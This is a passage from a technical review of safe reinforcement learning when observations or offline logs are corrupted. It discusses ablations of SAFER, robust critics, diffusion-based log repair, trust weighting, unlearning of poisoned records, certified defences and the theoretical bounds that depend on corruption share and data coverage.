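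The tests use the same ε as training and cover only two attackers, which both follow the gradients of learned critics. They do not show how SAFER responds to larger errors or to errors that build up over time, both of which caused problems for ADV-PPOL in later studies.

### Which parts of the M-step matter

Liu and colleagues also removed the parts of the M-step one at a time. The table again gives average reward and cost over the three test conditions. The "likelihood term" is the part of the robust objective that fits the policy to q* at the false observation.

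| Version | Ball-Circle | Car-Circle | Drone-Run | Ant-Run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full SAFER | 632 / 0.8 | 302 / 0.1 | 208 / 0.4 | 522 / 0.8 |
| No ordinary M-step | 165 / 0.0 | 11 / 2.5 | 0 / 0.0 | 46 / 0.1 |
| No KL limit at false observations | 545 / 5.8 | 361 / 23.5 | 92 / 0.0 | 146 / 1.6 |
| No likelihood term | 536 / 1.2 | 284 / 2.0 | 172 / 0.5 | 179 / 0.5 |

They conclude that the KL limit matters more for safety and the likelihood term more for reward. The Car-Circle results fit this conclusion well, since the cost rises to 23.5 without the KL limit. On Drone-Run and Ant-Run, however, the cost stays low without it and the reward falls by more than half. A policy that barely moves incurs little cost with or without the KL limit, so these two tasks give little evidence about how the limit affects safety.

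The version without the likelihood term resembles SA-PPOL, which also penalises a policy for responding differently to false and true observations. This version kept its average cost at 2.0 or below on all four tasks, while SA-PPOL with the MC attacker had average costs between 3.5 and 49.5, possibly because SA-PPOL gives its penalty a fixed weight, whereas SAFER raises the weight until the policy meets the KL limit. The two methods also build on different learning algorithms, so the comparison does not establish what caused the difference.

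How tight the KL limit is has a clear effect on safety. On three tasks, the authors trained SAFER with five values of ξ̃ and recorded the higher of the costs under the MC and MR attackers. The cost rose with every increase in ξ̃:

- On Ball-Circle, it went from 1.7 at ξ̃ = 0.03 to 5.4 at 0.11.
- On Car-Circle, it went from 0 at 0.01 to 5.8 at 0.09.
- On Ant-Run, it went from 0.2 at 0.05 to 12.0 at 0.12.

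This is better evidence for the KL limit than the theoretical bound, which predicts the direction of the effect but not its size. A tight limit reduced the reward more on some tasks than on others. On Car-Circle, tightening the limit from 0.02 to 0.01 lowered the reward under attack from 380 to 245, although the cost at 0.02 was still only 0.65. On Ant-Run, the reward hardly changed.

The right value of ξ̃ depends on the task, and a small change can push the cost over the limit. On Ant-Run, 0.07 gave a cost of 4.0, within the limit, and 0.09 gave 6.4, above it. The main experiments used values from 0.012 for the car to 0.06 for the drone and the ant. Without a rule for choosing ξ̃ in advance, a developer would have to attack trained policies to see which value works. This is easy in a simulator, but on a physical robot it would bring back some of the danger that benign data is meant to avoid,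 although it would take far fewer attacked episodes than adversarial training.

### Violations during training and the authors' limits

During training, SAFER also reached a given reward with far fewer violations than the on-policy methods on all four tasks. The gap is clear even on a logarithmic scale.

Liu and colleagues take this as support for their view that benign, off-policy data makes robust training safer. The comparison doesn't separate the effect of benign data from the effect of off-policy data very well. SA-PPOL also drives without an attack and still needed more violations than SAFER, which suggests that much of the reduction in violations comes from reusing data. The comparison also uses the highest reward reached so far in training, so it doesn't show whether the policy was safe or robust at that point.

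The authors say SAFER trains more slowly than methods that follow a policy gradient directly, because its separate E-step and M-step need more computation. They also tested it only on simple tasks. They attribute this to a general difficulty in off-policy safe learning, where future cost is hard to estimate accurately when violations are rare and episodes are long. They left to future work harder tasks such as those in Safety Gym, where robots must reach goals among obstacles. The CVPO paper had already named better estimates of future violations as an important open problem.

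Errors in the cost critic harm SAFER in two ways. If the critic underestimates the cost of crossing the boundary, the E-step selects unsafe actions for the policy to imitate. The attacker relies on the same critic, so it also fails to find the false observations that would lead the car across the boundary, and training never includes them.

### Replications, successors and offline versions

No independent replication of SAFER appears to have been published by October 2026. Later work addresses other parts of the problem, and most of it drops either the cost constraint or the restriction to unattacked data.

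*TCRL* keeps the cost constraint but gathers its training data under attack, and its experiments do not include SAFER. Its worst-case cost critic could fill a gap in SAFER, because computing the critic's training target requires the policy network and an accurate transition, but no attacked episode. In principle, the critic could learn the cost under attack from benign data, and the E-step could then keep that cost below κ. Neither paper tests this combination, and it might make the policy much more cautious because the target assumes the worst observation at every step.

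*Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness* reuses old data, as SAFER does, but has no cost constraint. A policy trained this way can therefore keep its reward under attack and still break a safety rule.

In Fan and colleagues' study of black-box attacks, regularisation protected policies more reliably than adversarial training did. SAFER contains elements of both, and its KL limit is close to that kind of regularisation. This is an indirect reason to expect some protection beyond the training range, but nobody seems to have tested it.

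A fully offline version would have to omit step 1, which collects fresh driving data. The robust M-step needs only states and a cost critic, so it would be easy to adapt. The E-step would be harder to adapt because it draws its candidate actions from the current policy, and a fixed log may contain no outcome for many of them.

*VOCE* (Guan, Chen and colleagues, 2023) offers a partial solution. Like CVPO, it treats constrained learning as an inference problem, but it learns from a fixed dataset. It uses pessimistic estimates of both reward and cost to limit errors from unfamiliar actions. Guan and colleagues report competitive rewards and better safety than earlier offline methods. However, the method is designed to handle missing data, not false observations at deployment.

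The 2024 paper *Towards Robust Policy* studies false observations in offline learning, though only for tasks with a reward. Random perturbations lowered the trained agents' normalised score from 0.87 to 0.71, and the strongest attack, which used a more accurate critic, lowered it to 0.32. A defence based on the critic worked well when the log contained varied behaviour with high rewards. It may not help when the log has mostly low rewards or comes from an expert whose behaviour varies little. An offline SAFER would probably depend on its log in a similar way, since its attacker and its E-step would both use a critic trained on that log.

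Other offline methods check actions while the agent is running. *Monotone Viability Learning for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) learns which states allow the agent to remain safe, then uses these estimates to certify actions that a separately trained policy proposes. It also describes V-OCBF, which learns a safety boundary and a model of the robot's movement from the log and uses them to filter out unsafe actions. Such a check could catch a bad action from the policy, but only if the observation is correct. If the sensor reports that the car is 0.07 inside the boundary when it is really 0.02 inside, the filter will approve an action that is safe only at 0.07.

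## Learning from a log whose states are partly wrong

SAFER offers no protection when the log itself contains errors. Researchers have tried four remedies for such logs: training critics that react less to bad records, repairing the records, giving more weight to trustworthy ones, and undoing the influence of records already known to be bad. Most of this work uses tasks with a reward but no cost, so it measures how well the learned policy performs but not whether its cost stays under κ.

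### How researchers corrupt a log

Experimenters usually start from an accurate log and damage it themselves, so that they know which records are wrong. Two numbers describe the damage. The corruption rate is the share of records they change, and the scale is the size of the change relative to the normal spread of each component of the state. Yang and colleagues use a rate of 30 per cent and a scale of 1 in their main tests. If σ_j is the standard deviation of component j across the log, a corrupted state has

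ŝ_j = s_j + u_j · σ_j, with u_j drawn uniformly between −1 and 1

Such errors are large compared with those in the attack experiments. If the car's position in a Car-Circle log had a standard deviation of 0.7, this protocol could move a recorded position by 0.7, 14 times the attackers' ε of 0.05.

The adversarial version instead uses 100 steps of gradient descent to find the u_j, within the same range, for which critics trained on the clean log assign the logged action the lowest value. A mixed version corrupts states, actions, rewards and next states independently, so at a rate of 20 per cent for each, 59 per cent of transitions contain at least one error.

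This protocol is convenient, but its errors differ from many real faults. Each error is independent of the previous one, whereas a miscalibrated sensor shifts the recorded states in the same direction for a whole drive. A method that compares neighbouring states should find isolated jumps much more easily than a steady offset. The experiments also test the trained policies with accurate observations, so the results do not apply to a car whose sensor is still faulty when the policy is used.

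Other papers vary the protocol. *ADG* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2025; a different group from SAFER's) corrupts states within whole trajectories rather than in separate transitions. *Density-Ratio Weighted Behavioral Cloning* (Pandian and Baheri, 2025) uses much smaller errors but corrupts up to the entire log. *Safe-RULE* (Jiang, Zhu and Kong, 2026) measures cost as well as reward, but it falsifies the cost and reward labels and leaves the states correct.

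| Method | Errors in the log | Share affected | Outcome measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| RIQL | Up to one standard deviation in s or s′; separate tests for actions and rewards | 30% of transitions | Reward |
| Sharpness-aware training | The same errors in s, alone or mixed with wrong actions and rewards | 30% of the log for each element | Reward |
| ADG | The same size of error in states, alone or with wrong actions and rewards | 30% of time steps | Reward |
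| Density-ratio weighting | Noise in states with a standard deviation of 0.05σ_j; separate tests for actions, rewards and transitions | 20–100% of trajectories | Reward |
| Safe-RULE | Dangerous trajectories with false costs and rewards; states correct | 5% or 15% of the data | Reward and cost |

### Critics that react less to bad records

Yang and colleagues built Robust IQL (RIQL), a version of IQL meant to resist corruption. IQL trains a critic Q towards r + γV(s′) and a state value V(s) towards the Q values of logged actions. It then imitates each logged action with a weight of exp(β(Q − V)), where β is 3 in these experiments. In Yang and colleagues' tests, this weighted imitation contributed more to IQL's robustness than its value learning did. They also prove a bound on the reward lost to corruption, and the bound depends on how well the log covers the policy's behaviour.

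RIQL makes three changes. It first rescales each state component to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, which probably stops components with large values from dominating.

The second change limits the pull of extreme targets on the critic, which wrong next states tend to produce. RIQL replaces the squared error with the Huber loss. For a difference x between target and estimate, this loss is

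x² / (2δ) if |x| ≤ δ, and |x| − δ/2 otherwise

With δ = 1, a target 10 away from the estimate pulls on it only as hard as a target 1 away, whereas under squared error it would pull ten times as hard.

Finally, RIQL trains three or five critics and uses a low quantile of their estimates. With five critics and a quantile of 0.25, it takes the second-lowest. The critics' estimates vary more on corrupted records, so the quantile falls further below their average, and policy training gives those records less weight. If the quantile drops by 0.5 while V stays the same, the weight falls to exp(−1.5), or 22 per cent, of its previous value. The quantile rule is a milder form of IQL's usual rule of taking the lower of two critics' estimates, which made values diverge when next states were wrong.

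RIQL greatly reduced the harm from wrong next states. Averaged over the three robots, it scored 57.6 with random noise in s′, compared with 18.6 for IQL, and 54.0 with chosen errors, compared with 9.3 for IQL. When Yang and colleagues removed the three changes one at a time in the mixed test, removing the Huber loss hurt performance most.

The gains were smaller when the state s was wrong, and later tests only partly reproduced them. The table gives the average score over the same three robots.

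| Source of the test | Random errors in states: IQL / RIQL | Chosen errors in states: IQL / RIQL |
|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | 33.5 / 39.4 | 34.4 / 52.2 |
| Xu and Chen | 34.7 / 33.5 | 31.1 / 43.2 |
| Liu and colleagues (ADG) | 28.1 / 22.7 | 36.8 / 28.1 |

Using the original code and settings, Xu and Chen found that RIQL had no advantage over IQL when the errors were random. In the ADG tests, where one wrong state affects two transitions, RIQL did worse than IQL with both kinds of error. Even in the original tests, plain imitation outscored RIQL on HalfCheetah with random noise in s, 33.4 to 27.3.

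RIQL also needs tuning. Yang and colleagues list different values of the number of critics, the quantile and δ for different robots and types of corruption. Someone with a real log would not know which part was wrong, and might have no safe way to try several policies.

Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) leaves the loss alone and changes the optimiser. Xu and Chen suspect that corrupted data leads training to "sharp" solutions, where a small change in the network's weights greatly increases the loss. SAM looks for flatter ones. From the current weights θ, it first moves a distance ρ in the direction that raises the loss fastest:

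θ′ = θ + ρ · ∇L(θ) / ‖∇L(θ)‖

SAM then calculates the gradient at θ′ and uses it to update the original weights θ. This doubles the number of gradient calculations. Xu and Chen apply SAM only to the network for V, because applying it to the policy or to Q alone made RIQL worse in a preliminary test.

With random errors in s, SAM raised IQL's average score from 34.7 to 46.1 and RIQL's from 33.5 to 39.3. With chosen errors, it raised IQL's from 31.1 to 43.8 and RIQL's from 43.2 to 50.4. RIQL scored lower with SAM in four of 12 combinations of robot and corruption, one of which had errors only in s, although Xu and Chen describe the improvement as consistent. They ran three random seeds and used different values of ρ for different robots. Their evidence for the explanation is a picture of a smoother reward surface for one trained model, so SAM may help for some other reason.

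He et al. believe their method, RPEX, is the first to handle corruption both in the log and in the data an agent stores when it later interacts with the environment.

### Repairing the records

Liu and colleagues tested deleting wrong states under ideal conditions, removing exactly the states they had corrupted. The learners still did not fully recover the performance they had with the clean log, especially when the log was small. Methods that learn from sequences failed because the deletions left gaps in the trajectories. ADG therefore tries to replace wrong states with better estimates, using only the corrupted log.

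It uses two diffusion models, one to find the wrong states and one to repair them. Diffusion models learn to predict the noise added to data, which also lets them remove noise from a sample. A diffusion model trained directly on a corrupted log would also learn to reproduce the log's errors.

ADG avoids this by adding so much noise during training that the original errors hardly matter. At noise level k, the model receives

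x_k = √ā_k · x + √(1 − ā_k) · noise

where ā_k falls from near 1 towards 0 as k increases. If x already contains an error with standard deviation ι, the total noise variance rises from 1 − ā_k to 1 − ā_k + ι²ā_k. For ι = 0.5 and ā_k = 0.9, it more than triples, from 0.10 to 0.325. At ā_k = 0.5, it rises only from 0.50 to 0.625. With enough added noise, correct and corrupted states look almost alike to the model, and it can learn from both what a normal trajectory looks like.

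The repair has three steps:

1. The first model examines a window of consecutive states and predicts how much noise the middle one contains. ADG rescales these predictions to run from 0 to 1 and flags every state above a threshold.
2. The second model trains on the unflagged states.
3. The second model replaces each flagged state with a denoised version that fits its neighbours. Any offline learner can then use the repaired log.

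The added noise must be strong enough to hide the errors but weak enough to preserve the information needed to detect them. Liu and colleagues compared three noise levels, and the middle one missed the fewest corrupted states. A model trained in the ordinary way could detect some errors at first, but soon started to fit them. Thresholds of 0.10 and 0.20 worked well, while 0.05 left too little data for the second model and 0.50 probably let in too many errors.

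The next table shows average scores over the three robots when 30 per cent of the states contain random errors. The Decision Transformer (DT) predicts actions from a stretch of the trajectory, and RDT is a version designed for corrupted data.

| Learner | Full log: corrupted / repaired | One-tenth of the log: corrupted / repaired |
|---|---|---|
| IQL | 28.1 / 43.0 | 10.1 / 15.8 |
| RIQL | 22.7 / 44.5 | 9.7 / 11.4 |
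| DT | 42.1 / 58.0 | 20.1 / 32.6 |
| RDT | 46.9 / 55.3 | 23.1 / 28.4 |

On the full log, ordinary IQL and DT did better with repair than their robust versions did without it, except on Walker2d, where DT and RDT differed by only a few points. Repair helped the value-based learners less when an attacker had chosen the errors. Over all 12 tasks in the paper, which include robot arms and hands, it raised IQL's average score by 50 per cent with random errors but by only 18 per cent with attacker-chosen ones. Attacker-chosen errors may look less like the random noise that the detector learns to recognise. The theory behind the detector also assumes Gaussian errors, although the main tests use uniform and attacker-chosen ones.

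ADG repairs a log before training. DMBP, an earlier diffusion method that looks similar, needs accurate training data and cleans the observations that a trained policy receives. It therefore addresses SAFER's version of the problem.

### Weighting trajectories by trust

Unlike ADG, density-ratio weighting requires a separate set of checked trajectories. For a vehicle, these might come from supervised test drives. The method uses this reference set to determine how much of the main log to trust, then trains the policy by imitation.

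A classifier learns to tell reference trajectories from those in the main log. For each trajectory in the log, it returns a number d between 0 and 1, which is higher if the trajectory resembles the reference set. The weight is

w = d / (1 − d), limited to the range from 0.001 to 2

If the classifier were perfect and trained on equal numbers of examples from each set, d / (1 − d) would equal the trajectory's probability in clean data divided by its probability in the main log. This ratio is used as the trajectory's weight, so a trajectory with d = 0.6 has a weight of 1.5 and one with d = 0.1 has a weight of 0.11. The policy then imitates every action in the log, with each action counted in proportion to its trajectory's weight.

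Pandian and Baheri prove that this method approximates imitating clean data, with an error that does not depend on how much of the log is corrupt. The result requires the upper limit on the weights to be at least 1 / (1 − q), where q is the corrupted share of the log. Their limit of 2 meets this condition only when q is at most 50 per cent.

In tests on four simulated robots, the method usually did better than plain imitation and two other offline learners. With noisy states on Walker2d, its return stayed between about 6,000 and 6,500 at every level of corruption, while plain imitation's return fell from about 6,500 to 4,500. On two robots, the method did 3 to 7 per cent worse than the best alternative when few trajectories were corrupted.

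These results provide little evidence about large state errors, because the noise had a standard deviation of only 0.05σ_j. Uniform noise of up to one σ_j, as in the RIQL tests, has a standard deviation of about 0.58σ_j, nearly 12 times as much. The reference set was also generous, at 20 per cent of the expert trajectories.

The results at 100 per cent corruption are hard to explain. With every trajectory's actions corrupted, the method still scored more than 10,000 on HalfCheetah, compared with about 2,500 for plain imitation. The log then contains no clean trajectories to favour, and Pandian and Baheri say that they use the reference set to guide the weights but not to train the policy. The result needs replication before anyone relies on it.

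A low weight from the classifier also doesn't show why a trajectory differs from the reference set. A reckless drive with accurate records and a careful drive with bad records may both receive a low weight. This is often acceptable for imitation, since neither is a good example to copy, but training a cost critic requires accurate records of reckless drives.

### Undoing poisoned records in a constrained task

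Safe-RULE tries to repair a policy that has already been trained on bad data. An attacker trains a policy to behave badly, records its trajectories and adds them to the log with every cost set to zero. In two of the three attacks, the trajectories have high true costs, and the attacker also labels them with high rewards. Dangerous driving then looks safe and highly rewarded in the log, so the trained policy tends to exceed κ. Software that calculates costs from wrong positions could produce similar labels by accident, but then the states would be wrong too.

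The method assumes that somebody has already separated the poisoned records from the clean ones. On the clean records, the reward and cost critics continue to learn from their usual targets. On the poisoned records, Safe-RULE pushes the estimated cost above κ and the estimated reward below a typical value for clean data. The cost critic's extra loss is

log(1 + exp(κ + m − Q_c(s, a)))

where the margin m is 0.5. The loss is large while Q_c is below κ + m and fades once it is well above. The policy then trains on the new estimates, with an adjustable weight on the poisoned records. This weight rises while the estimated cost of the policy's actions in those states is below κ + m, and falls once it is above.

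Jiang and colleagues write the goal as maximising estimated reward on the clean data while keeping the policy's estimated cost at most κ on the clean data and above κ on the poisoned data. The second condition is meant to make the policy reject the poisoned behaviour, not to make the finished policy exceed its cost limit. However, the poisoned trajectories contain real states, often close to danger, and in those states part of the policy's loss favours actions to which the critic assigns a high cost. A policy that reaches such a state after deployment should choose low-cost actions instead. The clean-data terms in the loss may outweigh this effect, but the method does not guarantee that they will.

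The experiments cover four simulated tasks, four offline learners, three attacks and two amounts of poison, for a total of 96 combinations, each with a cost limit of 10. The poisoned policies exceeded the limit in 77 combinations, and the repaired policies in 31. In a version of Car-Circle, under the attack that maximises cost, the results varied with the learner. BEAR-Lagrangian adds a cost penalty to a method that stays close to the logged actions, and COptiDICE reweights the log to resemble the behaviour of a good, safe policy.

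| Learner | 5% poison: cost before / after | 5% poison: reward before / after | 15% poison: cost before / after | 15% poison: reward before / after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BCQ-Lagrangian | 88.8 / 10.2 | 285 / 314 | 136.2 / 34.4 | 331 / 365 |
| CPQ | 52.4 / 0.0 | 367 / 381 | 195.9 / 0.7 | 174 / 345 |
| BEAR-Lagrangian | 64.6 / 3.9 | 447 / 353 | 94.1 / 2.9 | 438 / 389 |
| COptiDICE | 94.1 / 38.3 | 191 / 175 | 90.7 / 10.6 | 210 / 177 |

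BCQ-Lagrangian and COptiDICE account for 28 of the 31 remaining violations. The paper does not report how much results vary between runs, and its figures for the same setting differ. With 5 per cent poison, BCQ-Lagrangian's cost after repair is 10.2 in the main results but 7.6 in a later comparison, and only the first exceeds the limit.

Jiang and colleagues also adapted an older method, Trajdeleter, to take cost into account. It left 27 of the 96 policies above the limit, slightly fewer than Safe-RULE did, but the policies often earned a much lower reward. For example, with 15 per cent poison, CPQ's reward on Car-Circle was 47 after this method and 345 after Safe-RULE.

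Safe-RULE needs to know which records are bad, so a developer could instead delete them and retrain. Safe-RULE's advantage is that it is faster, taking 9 minutes on Car-Circle compared with 276 for CPQ. But Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that the repaired policy may not fully match one trained only on clean data. For a safety-critical system, retraining would usually be worth the extra hours of computing. Identifying the bad records is the harder problem, and ADG's detector could in principle help when the states themselves are wrong.

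### Why a good reward score may hide violations

None of these papers tests whether a method that maintains reward despite wrong states also keeps cost under κ. It may not, because robust methods reduce the influence of unusual records, and true violations are also unusual in a mostly safe log.

Suppose a cost critic used RIQL's Huber loss with δ = 1. In ten accurate records of the same manoeuvre near the boundary, nine lead to a future cost of 0 and one leads to 30. The true average is 3, above a κ of 2.59. Minimising squared error would give an estimate of 3. With the Huber loss, the nine zeros contribute a total gradient of 9x at an estimate x and the one violation contributes −1, so the loss is lowest at x = 1/9, or about 0.11. The estimate would be the same if the violation had cost 300. A larger δ would reduce this bias but give wrong records more influence.

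RIQL's low quantile would also have to become a high one for costs, in line with Safe-DQL's use of the higher of two estimates.

Filtering out records that a detector flags can also remove violations. Suppose a log has 100,000 records, of which 500 are violations, and a detector removes the most unusual 1,000. If these include 400 of the violations, the reward critic still has 99 per cent of its data, but the cost critic has lost 80 per cent of the violations it needs to learn from. The trained policy might earn nearly the same reward as before, so an experimenter who looked only at reward would not notice the loss. Wrong states already dilute the few dangerous records in a log, and careless filtering would leave fewer of them.

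Repair could cause a subtler error. If ADG flagged a genuine boundary crossing, its second model might move the recorded position back inside the boundary, where most of the data lies. The state-only version would keep the cost of 1 and attach it to a safe position, which is the kind of false record that repair is meant to remove.

Xu and Chen note that methods that look for uncertain or inconsistent records assume corrupted data will stand out, and that this may not always be true. Correct records of rare events can also stand out, which matters just as much for safety.

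The argument applies to some learners more than others. A policy that only imitates careful driving may benefit from giving reckless trajectories less weight. The work on the survival instinct found that strongly pessimistic learners can stay safe in several tasks even when the log contains no violations. The risk is greatest for methods that depend on a cost critic or on learning which states are infeasible. FISOR's failures on logs without violations show what can happen when evidence of violations is missing, but not how much of that evidence a robust method would discard.

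There appears to be little evidence on learning from corrupted logs under a cost constraint, and Jiang and colleagues call defences for this setting underexplored. Safe-RULE was evaluated on cost, but with correct states. The other methods were tested with wrong states, but only on reward. The closest experiment to combining wrong states with a cost constraint is the unsuccessful test of ADV-EM-CVPO, which had no way to find or repair bad records.

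A fairly simple direct test would be to corrupt the states in the existing Car-Circle log, keep the true costs, and train a constrained learner with and without each remedy. Besides measuring reward and cost, the experimenter would need to count how many genuine violations each remedy removed, moved or gave little weight.

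## What must be true of the data for a safety guarantee

A guarantee that a policy will stay under its cost limit extends to situations that no experiment has tested, but it depends on assumptions. These concern how large observation errors can be at deployment, what share of the log is wrong, which situations the log covers, how accurate its cost labels are, and whether some records are known to be correct. Most existing theorems give guarantees only about reward.

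### A limit on errors at deployment

SAFER's cost bounds hold only if every observation is within ε of the true state, which is hard to establish by testing. Suppose engineers compare 1,000 independent position readings with a precise reference and find no error above 0.05. They can be 95 per cent confident that at most 0.3 per cent of readings have a larger error. But at a rate of 0.3 per cent, 59 per cent of 300-step episodes would contain at least one such reading. To show with the same confidence that at most one episode in 100 contains one, they would need about 90,000 readings with no error above 0.05.

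The theorems on corrupted logs allow false records in the training data but assume that the trained policy sees the true state. If the sensor that corrupted the log stays on the car, the developer needs protection against both false training records and false observations during driving.

### A limit on how much of the log is wrong

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Corruption-Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning*, assume an adversary who inspects a clean log of N transitions and replaces up to a fraction q of them with arbitrary states, actions, rewards and next states. A theorem that holds against this adversary also holds for any accidental fault that affects at most a fraction q of the records. It offers no protection against a constant sensor offset, which makes every record slightly wrong, so that q = 1.

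Their main negative result concerns linear problems, in which the expected reward and the transition probabilities are linear functions of d known features of the state and action. For episodes of H steps, no algorithm can reliably keep its loss of reward below an amount proportional to d·H·q, however much data it has. This holds even if the adversary falsifies only rewards, and even if the learner chose how to collect the data.

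The proof is easiest to follow when each combination of state and action has its own feature, so that d is the number of combinations. Suppose there are 100 combinations, rewards lie between 0 and 1, and 0.1 per cent of the log is false. At least one combination makes up no more than 1 per cent of the log. If the adversary makes all its changes to that combination's records, it can falsify 10 per cent of them and raise their average reward by 0.1.

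Suppose the falsified action truly earns 0.05 less per step than an alternative, but appears in the log to earn 0.05 more. The same log could come from a world without corruption, in which the first action really is better. Whichever action the learner chooses, it loses 0.05 per step in one of the two worlds, and over 300 steps the loss can reach 15.

In ordinary supervised learning, the unavoidable error does not grow this way with the number of features, d. Zhang and colleagues explain that a reinforcement learner must make many separate estimates from one pool of data, so the adversary can concentrate on the estimate with the fewest records. Once d reaches 1/q, the adversary can falsify every record behind that estimate.

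The same argument applies to costs, which Zhang and colleagues do not discuss. The Car-Circle log has 435,000 transitions, so 0.1 per cent is 435 records. A log of that size from careful drivers may contain fewer than 435 records of a car holding its course at the very edge, and an adversary could set the cost of every one to zero. In logs from careful drivers, dangerous actions often have the fewest records, which makes them the easiest to falsify.

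### Whether the learner must know the share

If the log covers every direction in the feature space well, the learner does not need to know q, the fraction of false records. Zhang and colleagues prove this for an algorithm that works backwards from the last step of an episode. At each step, it fits the reward plus the estimated later value with a regression method that tolerates outliers. The remaining loss has one part that shrinks as the log grows and another proportional to q/u, where u measures coverage in the worst-covered direction. The bound is useless if q is larger than u, and u is at most 1/d for a problem with d features. With 1,000 features, the bound is therefore useless if more than 0.1 per cent of the records are false.

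With partial coverage, the learner must know q or a close upper bound on it. A choice between two actions, A and B, shows why. Suppose 50 of 1,000 records concern A, and all 50 have a reward of 1. The other 950 concern B and have an average reward of 0.5. There are two possible explanations:

- The log is clean, and A always earns 1.
- A always earns 0, and an adversary has falsified all 50 of its records, or 5 per cent of the log.

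A learner that performs well on clean logs has to choose A, and then loses 0.5 if the second explanation is true. A learner that allows for up to 5 per cent of the log being false can give A the lowest possible value and choose B. This loses 0.5 if the log was clean, but the guarantee allows that loss because the log contains so little evidence about A. An online learner could try A more often.

If we replace rewards with costs, A could be a manoeuvre at the edge of the zone with 50 records and no violations. Whether to trust the manoeuvre depends on how many false records the log might contain, and we can't determine that from the log.

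Caution also weakens the bound. With partial coverage, the loss grows with √q instead of q, where q is the false share, so reducing q from 1 per cent to 0.01 per cent reduces this part of the bound only tenfold. Zhang and colleagues leave open whether a better algorithm could close the gap.

*Corruption-Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with General Function Approximation* extends the theory beyond linear problems. It measures the total size of the corruption instead of the number of false records, which better suits a log with many small errors. The algorithm gives less weight to uncertain samples, and the log needs to cover only one good policy. The algorithm still needs the total corruption as an input. In linear problems, the loss due to corruption is proportional to that total times d/n, where n is the number of episodes, and this matches the known lower bound. A steady offset adds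 the same amount of corruption in every episode, so collecting more episodes would not remove its effect.

The dependence on d is a serious problem when a model has more features than samples. *Sparse Offline Reinforcement Learning with Corruption Robustness* (Tran, Nika and colleagues, 2026) replaces d with s, the number of features that actually affect rewards and transitions. If 10 features out of 10,000 matter and 0.1 per cent of trajectories are corrupted, d·q is 10 and s·q is 0.01. When the data cover just the best policy, the paper's bound grows with √(s·q), which is 0.1 in this example before other factors.

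Pessimistic methods usually apply a separate penalty to each state and action. Tran and colleagues found that these penalties can become so large in sparse problems that the guarantee no longer holds, so they use a critic that evaluates each policy pessimistically as a whole. Their most accurate regression method is too slow for large problems, and the faster one has a larger error. Sparsity is also an assumption about the task. In Car-Circle, the immediate cost depends on one coordinate, but the future cost also depends on speed and heading.

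### Certified defences

The bounds above leave out constants and compare the learner with an ideal policy, so they do not give a developer a number for a particular system, but a certified defence does. In *Multi-Level Certified Defense Against Poisoning Attacks in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Liu, Cullen and colleagues (2025; a different group from SAFER's) base such a defence on differential privacy, a technique for limiting how much any one person's data can affect a published result. They add noise to each training update so that changing a few records has little effect on the probability of learning any particular policy, and they train 50 policies this way.

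The method certifies two things for a given number of changed records. For a particular state, it can certify that the action most of the policies choose would stay the same. For the whole task, it gives a minimum expected reward. In one version, the minimum is

J_poisoned ≥ e^(−a) · (J_clean − bτ)

where J is the expected total reward, b is the largest possible total reward, and a and τ describe the privacy protection. More noise makes a smaller, and more changed records make it larger. If τ is negligible, the certified reward falls to half the clean reward when a reaches 0.69.

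The next table gives results on two Atari games for DQN, a learner that estimates the value of each action. The last column is the number of trajectories that could change without altering the chosen action, averaged over states.

| Game | Noise level | Average reward | Trajectories that could change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway | 0 | 20.1 | – |
| Freeway | 1 | 16.9 | 32.6 |
| Freeway | 3 | 16.0 | 102.4 |
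| Breakout | 0 | 385.4 | – |
| Breakout | 1 | 366.6 | 3.2 |
| Breakout | 2 | 268.4 | 16.9 |

At the highest noise levels, DQN lost 20 per cent of its reward on Freeway and 30 per cent on Breakout. Another learner, C51, lost 74 per cent on Breakout. On HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, the largest loss was 14 per cent.

On Freeway, the method can certify that reward falls by less than half when up to 7.17 per cent of trajectories are changed, or about 70 of 976. On Breakout, the figure is 2.05 per cent, or about 75 of 3,648. The paper reports 0.008 per cent on Freeway for COPA, an earlier method, but this is less than one trajectory in a log of 976, so the comparison is hard to interpret.

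The tolerance is much lower for changes scattered across the log. The same reward guarantee allows only about ten times as many changed transitions as changed trajectories, so 70 trajectories correspond to roughly 700 transitions, or 0.035 per cent of the two million in the log.

An unchanged action is not necessarily safe, because the policies trained on clean data may already be unsafe. The reward guarantee holds on average over the randomness in training, not for each of the 50 policies. Estimating J also took 500 test runs in a game, and such runs could cause harm on a road.

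Liu, Cullen and colleagues certify reward and do not test a cost limit. However, their proof gives an upper bound, e^a · J + bτ, that could in principle apply to cost, where J would be the expected cost without poisoning and b the maximum cost per episode. With a = 0.69, τ = 0.001 and b = 300, the expected cost after poisoning could be up to twice the clean cost plus 0.3. Certifying a cost limit of 5 would then require a clean cost of at most 2.35.

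### Coverage, with and without observation errors

Coverage compares how often the new policy would visit a state and action with how often they appear in the log. In the earlier example of a replay buffer, 10 per cent of the states lay near the boundary, but the new policy spent 30 per cent of its time there. The ratio is 3 near the boundary and 0.78 elsewhere. A strict measure of coverage takes the largest ratio, 3. A more lenient one, ℓ2 concentrability, takes the root mean square over the log:

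√(0.9 × 0.78² + 0.1 × 3²) ≈ 1.2

The lenient measure, the root mean square, is easier to keep small, but it can be small even when the log barely covers some states the policy visits. If the policy spends 1 per cent of its time in states that make up 0.01 per cent of the log, the largest ratio of the policy's share to the log's share is 100, but the root mean square is only 1.4. In the Car-Circle log, 0.01 per cent is about 44 records.

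Some theorems require the log to cover every possible policy. *Adversarially Trained Weighted Actor-Critic for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Wei, Peng and colleagues, 2024) points out that this is impossible in safe offline learning, because it would require data from every dangerous state and action. The paper's own theorem, which applies to both reward and cost, requires the log to cover only one reference policy, such as the behaviour policy.

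The difference comes from how the algorithm penalises cost. Many methods adjust the penalty weight λ by estimating the cost of each policy they produce during training. Some of these policies are reckless, and the log has to cover them too if the estimates are to be accurate. Wei and colleagues instead fix λ at a high value and maximise

Q_r − λ · max(Q_c, 0)

with costs shifted so that zero is the limit. The penalty applies only to cost above the limit. They conjecture that methods with an adjustable weight cannot avoid the stronger coverage requirement, but they do not prove it.

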